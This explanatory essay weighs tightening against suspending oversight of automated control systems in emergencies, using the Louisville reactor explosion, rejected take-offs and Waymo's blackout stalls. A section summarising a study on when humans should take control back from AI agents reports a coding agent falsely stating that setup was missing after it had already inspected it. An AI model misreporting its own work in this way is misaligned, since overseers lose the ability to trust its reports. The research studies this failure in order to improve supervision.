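# Should oversight of automated control systems be tightened or suspended in an emergency?

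## What do oversight and emergency mean in an automated control system?

An automated control system measures a process, compares the measurement with a target and acts to close the gap. Such systems run chemical plants, power grids, driverless vehicles and much of the trading in financial markets. Engineers set limits on what these systems may do, operators watch them and can stop them, regulators read their records after an accident, and some systems need a person's approval before they act. These are all forms of oversight, which is any arrangement that lets someone other than the acting controller approve, watch, stop or later judge what it does. A check is one act of oversight applied to one action. Checks take time, and an emergency leaves little time just when a wrong action can do the most damage.

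### The parts of a control system

Engineers class physical control systems as operational technology, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. These systems all use much the same basic loop. Sensors turn a temperature, pressure or speed into a signal. A controller, often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the signal with a set point, the value the process should hold. Actuators then carry out the controller's command, for example by opening a valve or starting a pump. The sensors measure the effect, and the loop repeats.

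A protection system, separate from the control loop, does nothing in normal running and acts only when a dangerous value appears. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018), a manufacturer's glossary, defines the basic control system as one that keeps the plant running in the desired manner and performs no "safety instrumented" function, meaning automatic protection such as a shutdown. Keeping the two systems separate is meant to prevent a fault in the controller from disabling the protection too. Finally, a human supervisor reads the displays, changes the set points and tries to take over when the automation fails.

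Reactor 6, which exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, on 12 November 2024, had all of these parts. *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), follows them minute by minute. The reactor cooked sugar into caramel colouring. A PLC opened and closed a vent valve to hold the pressure at 12 pounds per square inch (psi), and sent steam or cooling water through coils to hold the temperature at 300°F (149°C). The protection system was a separate relief pipe, with a disc that bursts and a valve that lifts at 75 psi, that could work without the computer or anyone's permission. Operators watched the readings from a control room 40 feet away.

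At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve closed without a command. A minute later the PLC correctly commanded it to open fully, but it did not move. Steam kept flowing because the temperature was still below its set point, and cooling water did not come on until about nine minutes after the valve closed. By then the sugar had begun to decompose in a reaction that produces heat and gas. A technician tried to turn the valve with a wrench and failed. The relief system opened at 2:54, and the pressure dipped, then climbed again faster than before. At 2:57 the vessel burst at more than three times its rated pressure and killed two employees. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to save the vessel. The plant's managers had not known that the sugar could react in this way.

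### Forms of oversight

Prior approval means that a person must approve an action before the controller takes it. If the Louisville PLC had needed an operator's approval to switch from steam to cooling water, it would have sent a confirmation request and kept the steam flowing until the operator approved the switch. Under live monitoring with a veto, the controller switches to cooling water by itself, and an operator who thinks this is a mistake can stop it. If no operator responds, the switch doesn't happen under prior approval but goes ahead under a veto.

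*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, ranks real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the system's output takes effect. The briefing adds that the operator must have enough time to react and an interface that allows a timely reaction, which matters a good deal in emergencies.

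A fixed limit is a check made in advance. An engineer decides that the pressure must not exceed 75 psi and installs a device that enforces the limit, however fast events move. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so its designers limit it with rules. They argue that such limits are enough without a human only where the designers have formalised every relevant scenario. The designers of Reactor 6 had not formalised the scenario that occurred there.

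A head office, a regulator or a regional grid operator may oversee a plant from off site, with the power to order it to stop or to forbid it to act without permission. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they say human oversight can span individuals, levels of hierarchy and separate organisations. An off-site overseer may approve actions or veto them. Either way, the message has to reach the plant, and the person deciding knows the plant only through instruments and telephone calls.

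After-the-fact review means examining an action from logs and reports once the controller has taken it, with consequences for misuse. It takes no time during the event, but it cannot stop the action. Whether it can lead to repair depends on the field. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, as Manheim and Homewood point out, but nobody can reverse an explosion. When harm is irreversible, they value review for giving managers incentives, preventing a repetition, and warning other firms.

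Louisville gives reason to doubt the second of those hopes. In 2003 another vessel at the plant burst and killed a worker. The CSB investigated and recommended a study of the hazards, and in 2009 a court-approved settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency required the company to improve safety. In 2012 the company tested the ingredients of one product and found a violent rise in heat and pressure. The next year it enlarged the relief systems of the two reactors that made the product. Staff then left, and when the plant installed Reactor 6 in 2021, it copied the relief design of an older reactor that had never received the larger valves. According to the CSB, nobody involved in the design had personal knowledge of the tests.

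### Oversight and control

Not everyone would call all five of these arrangements oversight. Manheim and Homewood complain that regulators and researchers use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They propose that control is operational and aims to prevent failure before or during the action, while oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works by detection, remedy and incentive. They borrow a definition of control from management research as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Under this division, the relief valve and the approval step are control, and the accident report is oversight.

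Live monitoring fits the scheme less neatly. Manheim and Homewood allow for "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and intervenes, but they insist that it prevents nothing unless that person has a control to use. The Louisville crew could see the pressure rising but could not open the valve. Whether someone oversees a system or helps control it also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. In the paper's example, an inspector rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line. The inspector oversees the system if it consists only of the production line, but is part of its control if the system includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to managers, and ask them to write down how the supervision works and what it is for.

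Gaube and colleagues use the word more broadly, requiring people both to monitor a system and to intervene in it. They distinguish three layers of human oversight: a real-time layer, where overseers halt or override single outputs; a systemic layer, where developers redesign or retrain the system; and a compliance layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts. The broad usage suits the question of emergencies better because the dispute is over approvals and vetoes, which the narrow usage assigns largely to control. Hardly anyone would want to suspend review after the event, since it delays nothing. The narrow distinction is still useful for testing whether any given overseer has a control that works in the time available.

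### Emergency, time available and safe stop

An emergency is a situation in which serious harm is near, there is little time to prevent it, and conditions are often ones that nobody planned for. At Louisville, lives were at stake, the personnel had about 18 minutes, and they had never seen temperature and pressure behave this way, although the plant had made the same product in the same reactor at least four times in the preceding month.

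An event can have some of these three features without the others, though. Fuel injection leaves almost no time for a decision, but it is an ordinary part of driving. A packing line may jam quickly and in a way nobody has seen before, but waste only some cardboard. A dam may develop a crack that threatens a town and that its engineers cannot explain, but they may have weeks to study it. A pressure surge may be fast and deadly, but familiar enough that the designers foresaw it and fitted a relief valve of the right size to deal with it. Arguments about "emergencies" tend to blur these cases, even though a rule that suits a fast, familiar fault may not suit a slow, unfamiliar one.

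Whether an event is unfamiliar also depends on who observes it. The reaction in Reactor 6 was new to the people in the control room, but it resembled what the company's own laboratory results had shown twelve years earlier. An emergency can also begin before anyone recognises it. The CSB quotes the process safety author Ian Sutton, who says that one of an operator's most important decisions is whether an abnormal situation is "trouble" or an "emergency". Plants try to settle this in advance with safe operating limits, values at which staff must stop troubleshooting and take predetermined action. Reactor 6 had such limits, 75 psi and 355°F, and the written response was to pull the fire alarm and evacuate. But no alarm marked the limits, the training had been poor, and the crew kept looking for the fault.

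The time available, which process engineers call process safety time, is the time between the start of a fault and the harm that follows if nobody acts. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, takes its definition from the international standard IEC 61508. It measures from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, an engineering blog post, quotes a different part of the same standard, in which the period ends earlier, when the preventive action has to be complete. The difference can be large. Reactor 6 burst 18 minutes after its valve closed, but the reaction was already accelerating after nine minutes, and at some point before the burst cooling could no longer control it.

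A check therefore has to share the time available with everything else that must happen:

*detection + check + action + response of the process < time available*

At Louisville, the reactor's image on the control screen turned red at 2:52, 13 minutes after the valve had closed. The operators had already noticed the readings, but a crew that relied on the screen would have had less than six minutes left for the other three terms.

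After a fault, the time left to save the equipment can also differ from the time left to save people. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, on the related standard for the process industries, distinguishes a hazardous event from the harm it may cause, which depends on whether people are exposed and whether they can escape. By 2:54 it was probably too late to save the vessel, but there was still time to save the people. The CSB calculates that they would have had about three and a half minutes to evacuate if they had started when the pressure reached its limit.

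The time available ranges from seconds to days, depending on the system. In another runaway reaction, at T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, the reactor burst about ten minutes after operators reported a cooling problem, according to the CSB (2009), though the fault may have begun earlier. Three invented cases show the rest of the range. A car travelling at 30 metres a second towards a stalled lorry 90 metres ahead will reach it in three seconds. A tank with three metres of free space, filling by a centimetre a minute, overflows in five hours. A power station with four days' stock of fuel can run for four days after deliveries stop. A confirmation request that takes two minutes to answer would come too late in the car, may use up a tenth or a fifth of the time in a reactor, and would make almost no difference at the power station.

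A safe stop, a halted state in which the system can wait without causing further harm, can change these calculations. For most purposes, a machine that reaches one gives its overseers as much time as they want. Analog Devices says the safe state of a large spinning motor is typically standing still, "unless it's a flying airplane". Reactor 6 was closer to the aeroplane, because shutting off the steam did not stop a reaction that heated itself. Even a real safe stop depends on who is around. Manheim and Homewood consider a driverless car that pulls over and awaits instructions. The design relies on someone noticing that the car has stopped, which may not happen once the operator uses it for deliveries with nobody inside.

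### What would "tighten" or "suspend" mean?

Suppose a company's reactor controller needs the shift supervisor's approval before it dumps an overheating batch. After an accident, the company lets the controller dump the batch without approval. It also sends the live readings to a second control room, whose staff can halt the sequence, and requires an engineer to examine every dump within a day. The company has suspended prior approval but added monitoring, a veto and review, so whether it has tightened or loosened oversight depends on which form is meant. A neighbouring plant might do the reverse, requiring a second signature for every dump but having nobody read the logs.

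Short statements of official policy leave the same gap. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. In its government summary, *Joint Guidance*, NCSC-NZ asks owners of critical infrastructure to "implement oversight mechanisms". SC Media's trade-press report, *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, highlights human-in-the-loop decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. An owner could strengthen all three in normal operation without conflict. But when a fault leaves only ten seconds to act, a rule that a person must decide conflicts with a failsafe that acts regardless, and someone must have settled beforehand which takes priority.

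It also matters which action the check applies to. Letting a machine shut down a reactor without permission is different from letting it restart the reactor or switch off its own protection.

Some people argue that emergencies call for more oversight of automated systems because the risk of a wrong action is higher. Others argue that some checks should be suspended until the danger has passed, since waiting for them also does more harm in an emergency.

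## Does higher risk call for more checks or fewer?

### The case for tightening

In normal running, a dangerous action usually needs more checks than a harmless one. An operator may change a set point alone, for example, but need a second signature to close off a relief valve. The case for tightening oversight extends this habit to emergencies:

1. A wrong action does more damage in an emergency and is harder to undo.
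2. The automation is running in conditions that nobody has tested it in, so it is more likely to act wrongly.
3. Haste breeds mistakes.
4. Someone who wants to avoid oversight can claim an emergency that doesn't exist.
5. Therefore, automated systems need more checks in an emergency.

The claim about untested conditions has the most support. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems cope with variation that resembles their training data, but cascading failures and crises often fall outside it. A system with no adequate rule for the situation may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Simpler automation has the same weakness, as at Louisville, where the controller kept heating a reactor whose vent had closed. The risk engineer Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, explains that designers cannot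 foresee every event in a system's lifetime, so operators have to complete the design on site.

The other premises are true but support the conclusion less directly. Higher stakes are a reason to avoid wrong actions, but in an emergency waiting may also do more harm than usual. Haste affects the person checking as well as the system. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves say that stress, information overload and bias degrade human judgement in a crisis, so a tired supervisor with ten seconds to decide may approve a bad action or block a good one.

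The history of political emergency powers shows that a claimed emergency can be a pretext. That danger is mainly a reason to check whether there is an emergency, rather than to check every action taken during one. A pressure sensor can confirm an emergency in an instant, and a later review can penalize false claims without delaying the response to a real emergency.

Sharma and Pursiainen would match human control to the situation rather than make every check stricter. They would let machines act alone to balance the load on a power grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. They would require human approval before a utility restores service or reconfigures its network, since an error there could do great harm. In an unexpected crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits within which the machines operate. Their paper is conceptual and draws on standards and crisis research.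 It doesn't test the scheme, but it shows that someone can accept the premise about untested conditions and still reject a general rule of tightening.

### The case for suspending

The opposing argument starts from what happens while the controller waits:

1. In an emergency, harm grows with time, so delay is itself a harm.
2. The person who must approve an action is often far away and knows less than the people and instruments on the spot.
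3. Whoever wrote the approval rules had normal conditions in mind.
4. Therefore, the controller should act without some of the checks that it normally needs.

Transport provides the clearest examples of dangerous delay. An airliner's collision-avoidance system advises the pilots to climb or descend when the closest approach is 15 to 35 seconds away, and they are supposed to respond within 5 seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact. Neither case leaves time to consult head office. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, uses these figures to argue that designers should consider time pressure when they decide how much authority a machine should have.

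Delaying an action does harm only if the action is right. If the controller is about to open the wrong valve, a minute's delay is a benefit. Delay also does little harm where the system can stop safely, or where the emergency develops slowly, as with a cracked dam that may stand for weeks.

If a distant checker knows too little about the situation, that is a reason to find a better-informed one. Distant checkers aren't always poorly informed, though. An engineer at a regional grid centre can see a disturbance spreading across several networks when the staff at one substation see only their own instruments.

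The fact that people wrote the approval rules for normal conditions is a weaker reason to suspend them than it seems, because people wrote most of the control program for normal conditions too. An emergency unusual enough to make the rules unreliable probably makes the program unreliable as well. Protective functions such as relief valves are an exception, because engineers designed them for abnormal conditions.

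### Can designers settle the matter in advance?

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro, a professor of management who writes on ethics and AI governance, argues for putting the effort into design instead of relying on human checks during the emergency. He accepts that the stakes are higher in a crisis but thinks tighter human control is the wrong response. In his view, late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and it depends on the same biases and gaps in information that the system was supposed to correct.

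Santoro imagines a police dispatch system that sends officers disproportionately into minority neighbourhoods. The fault lies in its training data, the measures it uses as stand-ins for risk, and the weight it gives to competing goals. These are policy choices, which he thinks officials should make openly before deployment. Managers might ask dispatchers to second-guess the system's recommendations, but that would not correct the underlying fault, and overriding the system in one district may have unintended effects on the others.

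Santoro's second example is a system that looks for threatening vehicles. White vans are so common that one means nothing by itself, but officers on the ground may notice that one is being driven oddly or is in an unusual place at an unusual time. Santoro argues, against what most people would conclude, that this judgement doesn't have to stay with the officers. If the cues are systematic enough to guide people, he says, designers can put them into the model, which will apply them more consistently than an officer under pressure.

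The argument is convincing for dangers that somebody understands. The Louisville case even offers it some support, because the company's own tests had revealed the danger, and approval or monitoring on the day could not have made up for a relief pipe that was too small.

Santoro's argument is less convincing for dangers that nobody understands yet. His claim about the van holds only if the cue is systematic, and a cue that no officer has ever met is not, so no designer can include it. Santoro wants investigators to ask why the designers did not anticipate a failure, but Inagaki points out that sometimes they could not have. In Santoro's policing example, the bias emerges over a series of incidents, so the managers have time to rebuild the model. Plant operators in the middle of an emergency have to use the existing design. Santoro still wants people to set the limits beforehand and watch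 the results for unintended consequences, so his main objection is to last-minute overrides.

### What is one check worth?

All these arguments weigh the same few quantities, and a simple formula shows how they trade off. The value of making one check on one action is

*V = pdL − fB − D*

Here *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches a wrong action, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it. The check may also block a sound action, which happens with probability *f* and causes a loss *B*. *D* is the loss from the delay, which occurs whether the action is sound or not. The check is worth making if *V* is above zero.

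The four cases below use invented numbers, in arbitrary units of loss:

| Case | p | d | L | f | B | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.01 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Higher risk, ample time | 0.05 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.3 | +15.6 |
| Emergency, 30-second check | 0.05 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.1 | 50 | 30 | −25 |
| Emergency, 3-second check | 0.05 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.1 | 50 | 3 | +2 |

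In normal operation, the check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 units on average. Wrongly blocked actions reduce that by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and the delay reduces it by another 0.3, leaving a barely positive net benefit of 0.4.

Now suppose that the action becomes five times as likely to be wrong and a mistake four times as harmful, but there is still plenty of time. The saving rises to 0.05 × 0.8 × 400 = 16 units. Subtracting the same 0.4 units as before for the check's downsides leaves 15.6, almost forty times the check's earlier value. People who favour tightening seem to have this situation in mind, and they are right to favour it here.

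In the emergency, the risk and the loss stay the same, but each second of delay now subtracts one unit. The checker is under pressure and catches only half of the wrong actions, so the saving falls to 10. Wrongly blocked actions are more common, and they do more harm because a blocked action might have saved the plant. They subtract 0.1 × 50 = 5. The net benefit is therefore 10 − 5 − 30 = −25 for a 30-second check and 10 − 5 − 3 = +2 for a 3-second check.

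The break-even delay follows from setting *V* to zero. The check brings in 10 − 5 = 5 units before the cost of delay, and a second costs one unit, so it is worth making if it takes less than 5 seconds. In general, if *c* is the cost of one second's delay, the longest check worth making lasts

*t = (pdL − fB) / c*

The 30-second check would do more harm than good even with a perfect checker. Catching every wrong action and never blocking a sound one would save only 0.05 × 400 = 20 units, while the check would lose 30. The 3-second check yields a small gain, but only on the assumption that a person who answers in 3 seconds catches as many errors as one who takes 30. If the hurried checker caught 40% of the wrong actions instead of 50%, there would be no gain.

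Under the formula, higher stakes alone do not determine whether to use more checks or fewer. If *L*, *B* and *D* all become ten times larger, so does *V*, but its sign stays the same. The answer depends on whether the loss from a wrong action has grown faster than the harm from delay. Between the second and third rows of the table, the loss stayed the same while the harm from delay grew a hundredfold.

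A veto reduces *D* to almost nothing. If the emergency's other numbers stay the same, a veto is worth having if the overseer stops more than a quarter of the wrong actions in time. But it helps only if the action can still be stopped once it has begun.

The answer can differ between two actions in the same emergency. Shutting down a reactor is urgent and seldom wrong, so checking that action would prevent few errors and could cause a serious delay. Restarting the reactor can usually wait, and a wrong restart could cause a second accident, so the plant should check that action more carefully than usual. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar distinction for power grids. They would automate stabilising the grid but require approval for restoring service.

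### What does the formula leave out?

The worked cases assume that every second of delay does the same harm. At Louisville, waiting did fairly little harm until cooling could no longer stop the reaction, and then it led to the loss of the vessel. With that kind of fault, a check may do almost no harm if it finishes in the time available, but it is worthless if it finishes just after. Analysts therefore have to determine whether a check can finish in time before they average gains and losses.

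The formula also uses a fixed *p*, but the check may change *p*. A trader who knows that someone will examine a risky order may never send it, so the check can be useful even if it catches nothing. If a firm suspends the check whenever a trader claims an emergency, traders may send risky orders more often and claim more emergencies. This is the pretext problem again, and the emergency rows of the table don't include it.

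It is hard to know *p* accurately in an emergency. Engineers can estimate it from past operation, but present conditions may be too different for that estimate to hold. This leaves people room to guess low if they want to skip the check, or high if they want to keep it. The value of *d* is also uncertain, because even a careful supervisor will probably approve the controller's mistake if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

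The formula also omits two factors that favour opposite sides. It covers one request at a time, but a real emergency may produce dozens that queue for the same person, which lengthens each delay and favours fewer checks. Because it uses averages, it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a town as equal to the certain loss of a thousandth of the town's value. Most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid that risk, which could justify a check that does more harm than good on average.

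### Who should decide on a rejected take-off?

An aircraft is accelerating along the runway when an alert indicates that an engine has failed. The pilot can continue the take-off ("Go") or abort it ("No Go"). The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of runway already used and whether the aircraft can climb with one engine out. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

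The rule is simple, but the decision is hard because pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin stopping (Inagaki, *Adaptive Automation*, 2003). In papers from 1997 to 2000, Inagaki asked whether the pilot or a computer should have the authority to decide.

Inagaki's probability model rests on three assumptions. The sensor that detects engine failure sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like engine failure, and may hesitate to say whether the alert is true or false. Wrong or late decisions cause losses that vary with the situation. Inagaki worked out the expected loss, given that an alert had sounded, and used it to compare who should have authority at different speeds.

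He proved that, under these assumptions, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances. This fits the formula above, because a pilot loses little by pausing at low speed to judge whether the alert is false, but close to V1 a second's hesitation can turn a safe stop into an overrun.

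The accident record supports part of this. Slides on take-off safety from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cover 97 accidents and incidents that followed a rejected take-off. The crew began to stop above V1, the speed above which the rule is to continue, in 55% of them, and the slides class 52% as avoidable by continuing the take-off. High-speed rejections make up 2% of all rejected take-offs but account for most of the overrun accidents. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that such accidents have sometimes killed several passengers and people on the ground and destroyed the aircraft.

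These figures do not show how often pilots decide wrongly, because they leave out late rejections that ended safely and continued take-offs that ended badly. The model is about engine failure, but in 79% of the 97 events the reason for stopping was something else or went unreported. A computer that relied on an engine sensor would have helped little in many of those events.

Sometimes the rule is also wrong. OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations, cites a 2017 accident in which the crew of an MD-83 airliner rightly rejected the take-off above V1. A computer that enforced the standard rule, which is to continue the take-off above that speed, would have overruled them. Inagaki would give the computer authority in the seconds when a pilot is most likely to hesitate, but in those seconds the pilot may also have noticed something that the computer cannot detect.

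A better display can help the pilot, but it may not remove the need to give the computer authority. A conventional alert reads "Engine failure", and the pilot has to work out that this means abort the takeoff before V1 and continue after it. Inagaki showed that if the pilot always has the final decision, the display should say "Go" or "Abort" instead. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) tested this idea and found the direct message more effective than the conventional one. But the pilot still made less accurate decisions than a pilot and computer who traded authority. An "Abort" message that is correct just below V1 may also be wrong by the time the pilot acts on it.

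There are options between prior approval and full automation. Engineers often use a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Inagaki adds a level 6.5, at which the computer acts while telling the person what it is about to do. He proposes it for emergencies in which the computer must act automatically but might otherwise surprise the operator.

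He and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a computer simulation of an emergency in which a steam generator tube bursts in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. They varied the reliability of both the operators and the automation. The time-limited veto gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, while acting first and informing the operator afterwards gave the lowest mental workload. Even for a single procedure, the best level depended on whether the designers cared more about speed or workload.

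Letting the computer take over also creates work, because computers can fail. Inagaki warns that if a computer may take control at any moment, operators may have to monitor it constantly on top of their other tasks. Inagaki and Moray (1999), who studied automation that can take authority when time is short, say that such automation is necessary for safety but that it is "not obvious" whether people will accept it. Their subjects trusted the automation more when it was reliable.

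The idea has nevertheless spread beyond aircraft. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, make a similar case for cars and argue that whether a human should have final authority depends on the context. Drivers have less training than pilots, which strengthens the case for automatic braking but also makes the car's behaviour more likely to surprise them.

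### When should a person take control back from an AI?

Inagaki's computer takes over because time is running out. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite transfer, in which a person takes over from an AI agent because the agent's errors are accumulating. The agent works on a long task, such as writing software, under a supervisor whose time is valuable.

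The researchers start from the idea that errors cluster. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing when it had already inspected the code that contained it. They call the failed read an action error and the false report a state error, meaning a mistaken belief about the project. Either kind of error may leave false information in the agent's working record and so lead to more errors.

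To describe this, they use a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists also use for aftershocks:

*rate of new errors = baseline rate + remaining effect of each past error*

Each error raises the rate of further errors, but the effect fades over time. A state error or an action error may lead to more errors of either kind.

The researchers first asked whether an agent's past errors help predict its future ones. They fitted their model to some of 163 coding sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. They also analysed 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents perform tasks with competing goals. In both sets, their model, which includes memory, predicted the errors better than a similar model without memory. They describe the analysis as exploratory, partly because the error labels are provisional and they had already tried earlier versions of the model.

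The second half of the paper simulates the supervisor's choices. In human mode, a person directs the work and decides how much effort to put into checking the AI's suggestions. In AI mode, a fixed program acts with only a slight automatic safeguard. The supervisor scores points for progress and for the quality of the finished project, and loses points for operating costs, checking, instability and each handover. Checking is assumed to weaken the effect of past errors, though some new errors occur even with maximum effort.

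A learning program then trained on simulated projects and kept the strategies that scored well. It had no access to the true error rate, so it used running tallies that each rose by one with every error and then decayed, some quickly and some slowly. After a cluster of errors, it was more likely to transfer control to the human. After a period with few errors, it checked less and was more likely to give control back.

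The researchers tested the result on 4,096 new simulated projects for each starting mode. All the scores are negative, so those nearer zero are better:

| Strategy | Starting in AI mode | Starting in human mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate ideal, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned switching with error memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without error memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
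| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Human always in control | – | −96.0 |

A program that used a memory of errors to switch control between the AI and the human did better than leaving either in control throughout. A switching program without the memory did worse than leaving the human in control throughout, even though it had access to the total number of errors. Information about how recent the errors were evidently helped the program time the handover. The advantage also depended on the learning method, since the same memory did not improve two other standard learning programs.

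The share of time under human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When projects started in AI mode, it was 0.9% if past errors had half their standard influence on future ones, 46.4% at the standard influence and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard. Cost mattered as much as risk, with the human share falling from 76.0% to 13.7% when the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value. An organisation using such a model would have to decide openly how much to pay for safety, because otherwise labour costs would determine how much human control it used.

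The simulation cannot show that human checking works, because Yan and colleagues assumed that it does. Their simulated person doesn't tire or panic, and the supervisor learns of every error at once. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection could let errors accumulate before anyone took over, which might make continuous supervision more valuable. Errors can become more frequent in the simulation, but their severity doesn't fall with checking or rise with clustering. The reported margins of error cover chance variation between simulated projects, but not how much the results would change if the program were trained again.

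A limit of their model that matters more in emergencies is that the supervisor chooses how likely a handover is to happen soon, but not when it happens. If the chosen rate is once every ten minutes, control passes after ten minutes on average, but sometimes much later. The researchers say that this mechanism is not an emergency stop and that a critical incident may require an immediate override, which they do not model.

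Even so, their central idea corrects a weakness in the worked cases above, which kept the chance of a wrong action at 0.05 throughout the emergency. Suppose a controller has just made several errors and the chance is now 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, the longest check worth making rises from 5 seconds to 35, and the 30-second check that lost 25 units now gains 5. A run of recent errors can therefore justify restoring a check that would otherwise not be worth making in an emergency.

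This would not help near V1, because the pilot has only one or two seconds however badly the computer has been performing. A supervisor would instead have to withdraw the computer's authority before the take-off began, based on its earlier errors.

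## What happens when machines must wait for human confirmation?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built its driverless cars to stop and request confirmation from staff when the software is uncertain how to proceed, such as at a dead traffic light. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out so many traffic lights that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stayed stopped in the road until staff replied.

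### The San Francisco blackout

The power failure began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) described its own part in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns to cross. Sometimes a car sends a confirmation request to a remote assistant, who advises the driving software, and the car stays where it is until the assistant answers. This is prior approval, or level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

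Some signals had failed by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to their depots. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a second-hand account of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says that the mayor had texted one of Waymo's chief executives to demand the suspension. The city's filing confirms only that the mayor contacted the company.

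Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when it had far fewer cars. It did so "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the blackout. The requests had worked in smaller outages, and the company said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

### How many cars stopped?

Waymo at first refused to disclose how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company's representative told the commission on 9 January 2026 that the figures were confidential, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo released some of them. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time and had 1,593 "stoppage events". The commission defines these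 as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, such as advice from a remote assistant. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to fetch the car, including some where it was already parked out of the way.

Waymo replied to its critics that some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because the cars were caught in heavy traffic, held up by erratic drivers, or waiting at ordinary bottlenecks. The company also said that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews each stop.

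Waymo's blog post adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved a two-minute wait. That supports Waymo's claim that the cars usually coped. But a single stationary car can block an ambulance on a narrow street.

The 96% figure also doesn't measure how long the cars stood there. A car counts as having resolved the stop by itself whether it drove on after two minutes or after an hour. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

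The same SFCTA page states that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. That is nearly twice the number of cars Waymo had in the area, so the page appears to count stops as cars. On average, each car made about 1.9 stops. Senator Cortese's office repeated the error in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, which cites approximately 1,500 stalled vehicles to argue for a new law. SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals is more plausible because it is 4% of 1,593, which matches Waymo's percentage.

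### What did the stopped cars do to the emergency services?

The city's evidence comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. It lists three occasions when Waymo cars got in the fire department's way.

The first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic to make room for the units behind them. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In a third case, a Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine was trying to reach a working fire. A dispatcher called the hotline at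 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The backlog of requests cannot explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge. The other two cases happened during the surge, but the filing doesn't show that either car was waiting for a confirmation.

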